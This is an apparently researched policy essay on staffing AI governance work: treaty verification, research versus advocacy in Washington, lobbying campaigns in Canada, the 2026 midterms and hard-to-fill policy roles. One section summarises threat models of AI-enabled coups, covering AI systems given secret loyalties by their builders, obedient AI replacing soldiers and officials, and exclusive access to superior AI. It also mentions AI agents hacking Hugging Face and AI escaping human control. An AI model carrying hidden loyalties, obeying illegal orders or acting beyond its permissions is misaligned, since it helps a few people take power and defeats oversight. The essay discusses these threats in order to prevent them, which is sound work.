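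Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they include verification and diplomacy in their proposals because slowing down would be impossible without preparation. Their endorsement carries more weight than one from people who already favour a halt. It supports hiring for work that is useful even without a treaty, such as defining incidents, testing network devices and building contacts in Beijing, more than it supports drafting the full text of a treaty that neither government has asked for.

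### Why a takeover would need fewer people

Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out. The troops didn't remove them, and within three hours of the declaration 190 legislators had voted to end martial law.

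Suppose drones had surrounded the building, one AI system had tracked the legislators' phones, and another had run the ministries when officials stayed at home. If those systems had obeyed the president, nobody's reluctance would have slowed him down.

A plot would also be easier to keep secret. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, it has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. With 20 people, the chance is 82%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully and frighten the rest, so the true difference is smaller, but replacing helpers with obedient machines still removes many chances for a plot to fail.

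*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a small research nonprofit, describes in detail three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after an army or government adopted it. Or a few people could have access to far better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents or develop weapons. The second and third routes are open to heads of companies as well as heads of state.

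### The proposed measures and who works on them

| Measure | What it would prevent | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require military and government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders | An obedient AI workforce | Legislatures, defence ministries, developers | Someone has to define which orders are clearly illegal |
| Inspect training and test models for hidden loyalties | Secret loyalties | Companies and outside auditors | A well-hidden loyalty may never show up in tests |
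| Give courts, legislators and watchdogs capable AI of their own | Exclusive access | Companies and governments | Wider access can also help criminals |
| Log sensitive uses and require several people to approve them | All three | Anyone running powerful models | Insiders may control the logs |

Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This common military safeguard reduces the risk that a machine starts a war, but it doesn't stop a coup if the human involved is the one who ordered it. Preventing a coup requires several people who can each say no and who don't all owe their jobs to the same person.

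Companies could refuse to supply AI for some purposes, but that protection is getting weaker in the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A reasonable argument for this order is that a company that can switch off an elected government's systems has a dangerous amount of power itself. The same argument supports writing the limits into law, where courts and legislators can enforce them against both the companies and the government.

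The same memorandum ordered an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by about 3 September. An organisation that started looking for a military lawyer when the memorandum came out would probably have missed the deadline.

Besides Forethought, the Institute for Law & AI has studied how to design AI agents that obey the law, and the Future of Life Institute has funded work on AI and the concentration of power. McAleese's headcount has no category for AI-enabled takeover. The closest is whistleblower support, with five full-time staff, and whistleblowers would matter a great deal if someone inside a company were planting a secret loyalty. The number of people who work mainly on AI-enabled takeover is probably in the dozens at most, though this is a guess.

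Many more people, including military lawyers, inspectors general, election officials and civil liberties groups, protect constitutions without thinking much about AI. Counting them makes preventing AI-enabled takeover look far less neglected. But a lawyer who knows when a soldier must disobey an order may not know how to write a contract that requires an AI system to refuse the same order. Someone who knows both would add more than another researcher describing how a coup could happen.

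### Will security agencies deal with it?

Security agencies have strong reasons of their own to deal with some AI risks. They already look for foreign hackers and for terrorists who want biological weapons, and an AI system that escaped human control would threaten them as much as anyone else. If they assign thousands of people to those problems anyway, a few more from nonprofits may not matter much.

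A takeover led by the head of government is harder for agencies to stop because they report to that person. The head of government also appoints their leaders and decides what is secret. The American testing centre reports informally to a White House office, so it would be badly placed to warn the public about the White House. Outsiders, legislators and courts have to do this work, but they mostly lack the technical help they need.

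The neglect this argument describes is most plausible when the suspects control the intelligence agencies. It is less plausible when the suspect is a company founder or a foreign general, because an agency would have good reason to investigate either one for planning to seize power.

### Is the interest only a fashion?

Sceptics can point out that much of the recent interest in this risk comes from a small circle, including the guests at the February Summit who wanted more work on it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with the kind of AI that the argument requires. If a few dozen people work on the subject, even modest funding could double the field within a year or two, and under the logarithmic rule that would halve the value of one more person.

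Some sceptics doubt the risk itself, because a person can use AI to seize power only if the AI does what that person wants. Anyone who thinks very capable AI is extremely hard to control, as Barnett and Scher do, should expect many attempted takeovers by people to end as takeovers by AI. But today's systems already follow most instructions, and a coup might not need near-superintelligent AI. The most important open question for ranking the two risks is probably how capable an AI has to be to replace a police force, and whether people could still control it at that level.

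The worry about concentrated power also long predates the Summit and extends well beyond it. AlgorithmWatch and the critics of the 2023 pause letter share it, although they are mainly worried about unaccountable companies rather than coups. Interest among leaders doesn't automatically create jobs. Someone considering this work could ask whether any legislator, defence ministry or AI company has requested it. A request would be better evidence of demand than another vote by people who already agree.

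The two subjects also conflict in one respect, because a government that could detect and shut down every large AI project in the world could use the same machinery to keep the technology for itself. Fist and colleagues rule out any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies. Verification designers could reduce the danger by requiring inspectors from several countries to agree before anyone shuts down a data centre, and by denying those inspectors access to the models inside. This work needs people who understand both inspections and coups, and very few have studied both.

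## Research or advocacy: which needs more people

A proposed inspection scheme or limit on military AI has no effect until a government adopts it. Some people develop such proposals and others persuade officials to act on them, and the field disagrees about how many should do each. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He concluded that many of the researchers should move into advocacy. Guests at the February Summit seem to lean the same way, since they often named advocacy as short of resources. Green-Lowe's conclusion holds under a fairly wide range of assumptions, but the November 2026 elections have strengthened the case for some kinds of research.

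### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe classified people using public websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, professors with no link to a research or policy group, and organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also left out anyone who thinks companies alone should make all the decisions about AI.

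He didn't publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it to people he trusted. Outsiders can't check how he classified anyone. He also had an interest in the result, since CAIP was about to run out of money and most of the field's big funders had turned it down. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which worked against his case, since counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, and counting them as advocates would lower it to 3.1.

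The reliance on job titles is a bigger weakness, because a policy analyst at a think tank may spend a good part of the week talking to congressional staff. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as full-time advocates, which lowers the ratio to 2.8. If they spent 30% of their time on it and did it equally well, the ratio would be only 1.2. A survey of how policy researchers spend their week would be more useful than another LinkedIn search.

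The count is also getting old. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI safety PACs (political action committees, which raise money to influence elections) had become a major source of campaign funding. Some of the growth has probably gone into staff who visit legislators, not only into election advertising.

### Should support staff ever outnumber the people they support?

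Green-Lowe ranks work by its distance from the decisions that change what AI companies do. Legislators, regulators and judges make those decisions. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on proposals are three, and people who write general theory are four. He argues that support work is valuable only in proportion to the number of people it supports. A surveyor is a great help to a crew of a thousand builders but almost no help to a single carpenter, who can build only a few houses anyway. He thinks the field, with fewer than 60 advocates, can't make use of 200 researchers.

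The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which group should be larger. Airlines, for example, employ far more mechanics and ground staff than pilots, even though flying is the central task. People other than advocates also use research. An official at the US testing centre or a lawyer at an AI company can use a paper on audit standards without a lobbyist's involvement, so the researchers in Green-Lowe's count serve many more than 56 people.

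### A model with two inputs

A simple formula shows how much depends on the ratio. Let R be the number of researchers and A the number of advocates, and suppose that

output = R^a × A^b

where a and b measure how strongly output responds to each. Increasing the number of researchers by 10% raises output by about 10a%, and increasing the number of advocates by 10% raises it by about 10b%. One more researcher adds a × output ÷ R, and one more advocate adds b × output ÷ A. Dividing the second by the first gives the value of an extra advocate compared with an extra researcher:

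(b/a) × (R/A)

With Green-Lowe's numbers R/A is 3.6, so the answer depends on a and b:

| a/b | Value of one more advocate, measured in researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 |

Nobody can observe a and b, but one way to think about them is to compare a 10% increase in researchers, which is 20 people, with a 10% increase in advocates, which is about six. Someone who expects these two groups of new people to do equal good believes that a equals b, and should prefer one more advocate to one more researcher by a wide margin. To prefer the researcher, they would have to think the 20 researchers would do more than 3.6 times as much good as the six advocates.

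The advantage shrinks as more people switch. If a and b are both 0.5, moving 50 researchers into advocacy raises output by 20%, while moving 73, enough to make the two groups equal, raises it by only 22%. People also differ in what they are good at. When a equals b, a researcher who would be half as effective as a typical advocate should still switch, but one who would be a fifth as effective shouldn't.

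Research and advocacy can each be useful without the other, since a researcher can send a memo straight to an official and an advocate can promote ideas that are ten years old. Multiplying the two inputs rules this out. If research and advocacy were perfect substitutes, the ratio between them would not matter, and the better choice would be whichever person achieves more. In an intermediate version, which uses the square root of the ratio, an advocate is worth 1.9 researchers instead of 3.6.

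The comparison also depends on how many people outside the field do research or advocacy, and counting them on only one side can produce almost any answer. If universities have another 400 people doing useful research, the ratio is 10.8 and the case for advocacy is far stronger. But if unions, consumer groups and child safety campaigners supply another 200 advocates, the ratio falls to 2.4.

The value of another advocate may also depend on how many lobbyists are on the other side. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Green-Lowe's count, though many of them work on copyright, energy or privacy. If influence depended on a side's share of all the lobbyists, one more advocate would add less to an outnumbered side. The side's share would rise by 0.24 percentage points when 56 advocates face 299 lobbyists, compared with 0.44 when 56 face 56. A small side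 may do better to choose issues that the companies' lobbyists aren't working on.

### Segerie's case that political will is the constraint

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, argued in July 2026 that the field already has more good ideas than governments will use. He did so in the same essay as the audit of UN submissions, and has the same interest in persuading funders. SaferAI rates the best AI company at 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without any new research, but Segerie thinks competition will keep them from doing so until governments insist.

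He thinks too few officials understand the danger for governments to insist. He ranks policymakers on a scale that starts at level 0, which roughly means they have had a first serious conversation about the risk. At least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums hadn't reached that level. He reports that 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that nearly all of those 40 were at level 0 or 1. He puts roughly three at level 3, and his examples are senators who have introduced bills.

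Segerie also reports that the number in Congress had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every 5.5 months. But growing from a handful to 40 in three and a half years takes only about three doublings, or one every 14 months, so the 5.5-month rate may describe only the recent past. Growing from 40 members to a majority of Congress would take a little under three more doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

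*What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, so individual ratings could easily be wrong. It also distinguishes taking AGI seriously from worrying about the dangers of AGI itself, which Segerie's total does not. Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, for example, took AGI seriously but worried only about losing a race with China. An advocate who convinces such people only that AI will be powerful may make them want to build it faster.

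Segerie doesn't expect one meeting to change much. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on ten-minute conversations at voters' doors, which shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people, and that funders are wrong to refuse a grant because another group already covers an institution. The comparison with voters is loose, since a legislator's aide who has never heard of the subject might learn a lot in half an hour. The study also doesn't establish that ten conversations would have ten times the effect. It is still plausible that officials need repetition. If so, a lone advocate with a long list of targets may do less than one who returns to the same 20 offices.

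He would like the United States to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. In the two-input model, three advocates per researcher is the best ratio only if b is three times a. That is a strong claim about how much more persuasion achieves than analysis, and his evidence doesn't establish it.

### Objections and replies

Clumsy advocacy can turn people against the cause, whereas a weak paper usually wastes only its author's time. The main worry is partisanship. Advocates worked with the Biden administration on an executive order about AI, and some Republicans then opposed its contents because Biden had signed it. Green-Lowe agrees that it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported. He recommends hiring staff from both parties and endorsing bills with sponsors from both. So far, opinion on AI hasn't split along party lines. Wiblin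 reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that almost 80% of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But the risk of a split grew in 2026, when Democrats campaigned against Big Tech while President Trump opposed binding rules. Advocates can't prevent a split by not advocating, and those whom Republicans trust have become more valuable.

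Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that a hurried law would lock in bad rules and hand power to an incompetent and self-serving government. Laws do last. On average, Congress has fully repealed fewer than one per term. Segerie answers that the disagreement is really about the odds of an AI takeover, because if they are near one half, doing nothing is far worse than passing a flawed law. This is a good argument against having no law at all, but a weaker defence of any particular bill, since a bad one could leave the danger unchanged and use up the best opportunity to reduce it. A former CAIP employee suggests expiry dates and compulsory reviews, which would limit the damage whichever side is right.

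Another danger is that people who become alarmed without knowing what to ask for will do something harmful. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, gives the example of people worried about AI who founded new AI companies, including OpenAI. Segerie accepts part of this, but replies that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice and supporting state laws. Ngo's objection is a reason to send drafters along with advocates, so that an official who asks what to do gets a usable text.

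Segerie has more sympathy with people who fear losing access. International institutions invite CeSIA partly because it looks like a neutral expert body, and he thinks a pure campaign group can have only limited influence there. Mature fields handle this by having separate organisations for quiet advice and public pressure. An employee of an advisory organisation could lose invitations by joining a protest, so job seekers should find out which kind of organisation they are applying to.

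Perhaps advocates could wait for a crisis, as aviation safety advocates largely did. In July, Segerie argued that no warning was likely to be clear enough to convince officials, because even after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, people in ministers' offices kept asking him whether it was hype. The events of the following months are the best evidence against him. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and in September a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that American lawmakers from both parties proposed new rules. Guthrie, whom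 the earlier ratings had marked as worried only about China, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

Events seem to have moved more politicians in three months than advocates had in three years. Twenty countries signed a statement at the UN on 22 September that mentioned the recent incidents and proposed exploring an international body to set standards and enable verification. But on the same day Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The countries that signed used ideas that researchers had worked on for years. A crisis therefore makes both advocacy and research more useful, provided they were done before it came.

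The last objection is that known practices may not be enough, in which case persuading governments to require them would give false comfort. SaferAI's ratings support this too, since a company following every existing best practice would still fall 41 points short of full marks. Segerie replies that a harder problem calls for more time, and that only political will can provide it. He is probably right, but much of the time gained by slowing development would go to research.

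### What CAIP achieved

CAIP was unusual in lobbying Congress openly about catastrophic risk. Its main proposal was a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate the most dangerous models. In two years its staff had more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and held eight briefings that reached over 150 people. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, one of which gave a safety office wider powers. That is about one office for every 135 meetings, though the staff also used the meetings to build relationships for later.

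CAIP closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. According to a former employee's history of the organization, nobody really knows how much it achieved, and it made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two of its founding team left early over disagreements about direction. Several people who knew the funders blamed the lack of funding more on these problems than on any general dislike of advocacy.

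The closure is therefore poor evidence that lobbying fails or that funders neglect it. It does suggest that experienced managers are scarce in this work. Legal and tax rules also limit who can give to a lobbying group, so even a competent group may struggle to replace a single lost donor.

### ControlAI in Canada

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Its Canadian campaign is led by Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. ControlAI says that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Buteau alone briefed 34 in February 2026. It asks them to support its *Campaign Statement*, which calls for Canada to negotiate an international ban with a system for verifying it.

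Thirty-three politicians from several parties backed the statement. That is a very high number for 120 briefings and so radical a request, but it may overstate how persuasive the briefings were. One MP signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, so the 33 names may represent many fewer separate decisions. Politicians who agree to a briefing are also likely to be more sympathetic than the rest.

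Canada's Parliament then held hearings. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, told a House of Commons committee that extinction was the most urgent problem AI poses, and Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, gave similar evidence to the Senate. The group says its campaign led to the hearings, which is believable given how many parliamentarians it had met. It also reports that more than 110 British lawmakers have joined its coalition and that its work led to two debates in the House of Lords.

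Its influence on the Canadian government is much harder to establish. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney called for an international "technology stability" board, and his AI minister discussed it with other G7 countries. The board would test models, which falls far short of a ban. The proposal followed the Hugging Face hack and the companies' own warnings, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI who has warned about extinction for years, also lives in Canada, and the government funds his nonprofit. At a conference in Montreal, the AI minister avoided directly answering whether AI posed an existential risk, CityNews reported.

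By December, MPs from several parties were interested in creating a permanent committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*). If it is created, members who had a briefing before the crisis will probably ask better questions because of it. The benefit is modest, but one capable person produced a good deal of it, in a legislature where few others were doing the same work. A second person like Buteau would probably add more in another country's parliament than in Ottawa.

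### The midterms

The American elections of November 2026 look at first like a victory for advocates. Two networks of AI money took opposite sides, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

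The industry's network had the higher win rate, 85% to 59%, but only because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. Those losses don't show that the safety side's money worked, because Democrats won almost everywhere and both AI networks mostly stayed out of the general election. The clearest direct contest was a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost that race after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

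Voters' own views probably mattered more than either network. Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. Either way, members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

In the two-input model, voters have done some of the advocates' work. If the election did as much for political will as doubling the number of advocates, the effective ratio of researchers to advocates would fall from 3.6 to 1.8, and each researcher would become more valuable. There are already signs of this in Washington. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) says Democrats won "with little consensus" on AI. Their proposals range from technical standards and independent audits to new liability laws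 and a federal charter like those for banks, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Within months, someone has to work out which of these would reduce the danger and write them into a bill.

Hashim expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027. Wiblin is less hopeful because Democrats will need Republican votes. They will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, which leaves them four votes short of ending a filibuster in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would be 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 40 short in the House. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as protecting models from theft. Progress on anything stronger depends largely on people who can persuade Republicans.

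### Who is missing from advocacy

The most obvious shortage in Washington is of conservatives with real experience of Congress. Many of the people who understand catastrophic risk best are computer scientists or philosophers, and few of them have worked in politics. When the Center for AI Policy closed, the field had more than ten training programmes for researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. Most of the field's advocates had at least ten years' experience, which left few ways in for beginners.

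Europe has even fewer advocates. Segerie guesses that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. Companies and their representatives, by contrast, had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, while civil society groups of every kind had 12, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying.

The field also needs advocates who don't depend on AI companies. Public First gets part of its money from Anthropic, which may be sincere about regulation but would also benefit from rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. After an AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball said that people in global policy circles see AGI as an American imperialist idea. A union official or retired general who had independently come to take AGI seriously might persuade them even if a better-informed person from San Francisco couldn't.

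### Whether to open with extinction

Extinction seems to be a poor opening topic for the general public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The order is clear, though the scores don't mean that seven times as many people would act on environmental damage as on extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) suggests some reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they find rapid, accelerating change hard to imagine, and a story in which everybody dies gives them nobody to rescue.

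People's behaviour is consistent with the trial's result. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. But people who organise against a data centre mostly just want to stop it from being built. Over 30 ballot measures restricting data centres passed in November, and none of them requires a company to test its models or report an incident. It is reasonable to hope that these campaigns will grow into support for rules on frontier AI, but this has hardly been tested.

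Legislators may respond differently, because considering national dangers is part of their job. Buteau tells them about extinction risk from the start and discourages them from mixing it with other issues. His results suggest that this doesn't put politicians off, though nobody has run a trial comparing it with a softer approach. Frankness also helps when the request is large, because an MP who supports a ban on superintelligence over electricity bills will drop it once someone offers cheaper electricity.

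In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This contradicts critics' concern that the extinction argument distracts people from harms that are already happening. An advocate can therefore start with whatever an audience cares about, as long as they bring up the larger risk later. Segerie believes many organisations never do, and regrets that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website.

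### What still needs research

Nobody knows what leads a minister's adviser who cares about cyberattacks to start caring about loss of control. Researchers have tested messages on voters, but advocates who meet officials work almost entirely from experience. Research on what persuades people can be cheap. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, puts the full budget for experiments with about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States at $52,750. Trials with officials would be smaller and harder to arrange, but even a careful record of what was said in 100 meetings, and what each office did next, would be better than what advocates have now.

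Other gaps come from decisions that haven't been made yet. The EU AI Office has to decide which safety measures to demand from companies, and Congress has to choose between licensing, liability and audits. More than 200 of the UN submissions call for "red lines", which are useless until someone defines when an AI system has crossed one. Segerie would also fund research that might prove him wrong, such as whether a takeover by people would be worse than one by AI, because the answer could change what advocates ask for.

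General overviews of AI risk are harder to justify now. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month and what those officials will do differently as a result. He says someone who has spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to a person with the authority to use it.

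## Which policy roles are hard to fill

People who have worked in government are among the hardest for employers in AI governance to find, and their experience makes the papers they write more likely to reach the right official. Employers also struggle to find Mandarin speakers, EU citizens who know about AI, and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. There are too few supervisors and paid posts for the many new researchers. The evidence for all of this is limited, because employers have described their difficulties in only a few small surveys and rarely publish how many suitable people applied for a post or how long it stayed empty.

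### How a post can attract hundreds of people and stay empty

Suppose 20 think tanks each advertise one post, and the same 400 people apply to all of them, but only 12 could do the work. At least eight posts stay empty, even though each drew 400 applications. A job market can therefore be crowded for applicants while employers still face a shortage of qualified people.

The word "shortage" can refer to four different problems, which need different evidence and different remedies:

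| What is scarce | Evidence that would show it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Few people apply, even though the employer advertises widely and pays well | Telling more people about the work |
| Applicants who meet the bar | Many apply, few pass the work test, and the employer advertises again | Training, better pay or a search in other fields |
| Supervisors | The employer has money but turns away people who passed, because nobody has time to manage them | Experienced people who are willing to manage |
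| Funded posts | Several employers would take the same person if someone else paid the salary | Money, or permission to hire |

A shortage of supervisors can look from outside like a shortage of good applicants. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to train newcomers, so they hired only candidates who needed very little supervision. With more supervisors, they could hire some of the people they now reject. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

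Pay also affects how hard a role is to fill, since an employer may find nobody suitable at one salary and several people at twice that. The organisations in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* mostly have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the pay of big technology companies. They look for people who care enough about AI risk to accept less, which leaves fewer candidates.

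### What employers report

The largest of the surveys, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. They had difficulty finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI, and chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many leaders named each group, so readers can't tell how common each difficulty was. It also doesn't say how many leaders it invited or what share of the 38 run policy organisations.

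The MATS interviews are more informative about what "policy experience" means, although most of them concerned technical work. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have. Candidates can learn those facts from books, but MATS concluded that they need mentoring and internships inside government to learn when to raise an issue, how to work with people in both parties, and how to get a proposal through a bureaucracy.

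Employers seem to disagree about how much experience is enough. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey suggested that one to three years is plenty. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted a policy lead with a strong network and a record of turning technical research into clear memos, which usually takes longer to acquire. The two groups probably differ because the leaders were talking about entering the field, while the hiring managers were describing someone who could take charge of a project immediately.

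The need for political experience seems to have grown since 2023, when Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They mainly wanted researchers who could develop their own agendas, especially ones that led to concrete policy proposals. Few candidates could both judge whether a policy would do good and work out exactly what an agency should do. Clarke's account was still the most comprehensive public one Weronika Żurek found for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring. Newer, unpublished data in the review suggest a need for experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. That shift would make sense because governments now have rules to enforce and bills to write.

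Żurek describes public information on governance organisations' hiring needs as "close to zero" and is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. The sources are also less independent than they look, because the review relies heavily on a few people who publish a lot, particularly at MATS, and some of the 38 leaders may have been among the 23 people MATS interviewed. MATS, BlueDot and GovAI all train people for these jobs, so reports of a shortage help them attract applicants and funding. The four sources' agreement on government experience is still some evidence, but it is probably closer to one or two independent opinions than to four.

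In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Żurek counted the skills listed for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Policy skills appeared in 24.4% of the postings, and almost half of those also listed research skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, which hires many engineers, posted more than half of the public-sector jobs. About three quarters of the postings from other public bodies listed policy skills.

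These counts show what employers want, but not what they have trouble finding. A job filled in a week counts the same as one that is never filled. Employers also fill many jobs without advertising them, and Żurek expects senior jobs to be heavily underrepresented on the board.

The surveys and job data predate the November elections, so they miss any extra demand from the new Congress for people who can draft bills or win Republican votes.

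### How many people are training for these jobs

Many people now enter the field through fellowships, which usually last a few months and pair a newcomer with a mentor. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, mostly in technical subjects, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage.

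A 3% acceptance rate is less discouraging than it sounds, because people apply to several programmes. If the decisions were independent, someone who applied to ten programmes with that acceptance rate would have a 26% chance of getting at least one place. The true chance is lower for most people, because programmes look for similar qualities and tend to reject the same applicants.

There are probably more new governance fellows each year than jobs for them. Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guesses that the number of fellows they produce each year is in the mid-hundreds. If that means 500, one year's fellows would outnumber the 489 staff in McAleese's non-technical table. At the 30% annual growth that McAleese estimated, a field of 500 adds 150 posts a year, which is less than one for every three fellows. A field of 2,000 would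 add 600, but many of those would be government jobs that go to career officials who have never done a fellowship. The相 shortage of jobs is not certain, because staff who leave also create vacancies and some fellows already have jobs to return to.

Individual employers take very few people. GovAI, one of the best-known research groups, took on 11 new Research Scholars in 2025. Some people respond to the lack of jobs by doing one fellowship after another, which *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls "fellowship hopping".

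Yet at least a few governance fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for. The Washington think tank IAPS offers up to 45 places in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, depending on the quality and mix of applicants. Organisers may not have found enough people who meet basic requirements, or they may have set the bar too high. Żurek suspects that programmes lose many promising people, because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

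Results from two placement programmes suggest that money for posts is a separate constraint. Horizon places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington and funds them for one to two years. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), which reposted Horizon's call for applicants, most fellows get several offers and nearly all find a host. In Europe, Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 moved into jobs in advanced AI policy and safety. It was seeking another €200,000, partly to enable more placements.

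Both organisations are describing their own success, and Horizon chooses its fellows carefully before any office sees them. An office may also accept free help that it wouldn't pay for. A better measure of demand would be the share of hosts that hire their fellow once the outside funding ends.

### The roles compared

The table gives the most likely kind of shortage for each role and how good the evidence is.

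| Role | What is scarce | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | Supervisors and funded posts | Good for technical research, fair for governance |
| Experienced political operator | People who meet the bar | Fair: several surveys agree, but none gives counts |
| Person with technical and policy skills | People who meet the bar, and in treaty verification applicants of any kind | Fair: employers have reported the need since 2023, but the newest data are unpublished |
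| Lawyer | Unclear, since few employers advertise legal posts | Weak |
| China specialist | People who know both the language and the institutions | Weak: leaders named Mandarin speakers, which is only part of the job |
| EU citizen who knows about AI | Eligible people who know the subject | Good on the cause, fair on the size |
| Communicator | People with judgement and trusted contacts | Fair: employers ask for them, but nobody has counted unfilled posts |

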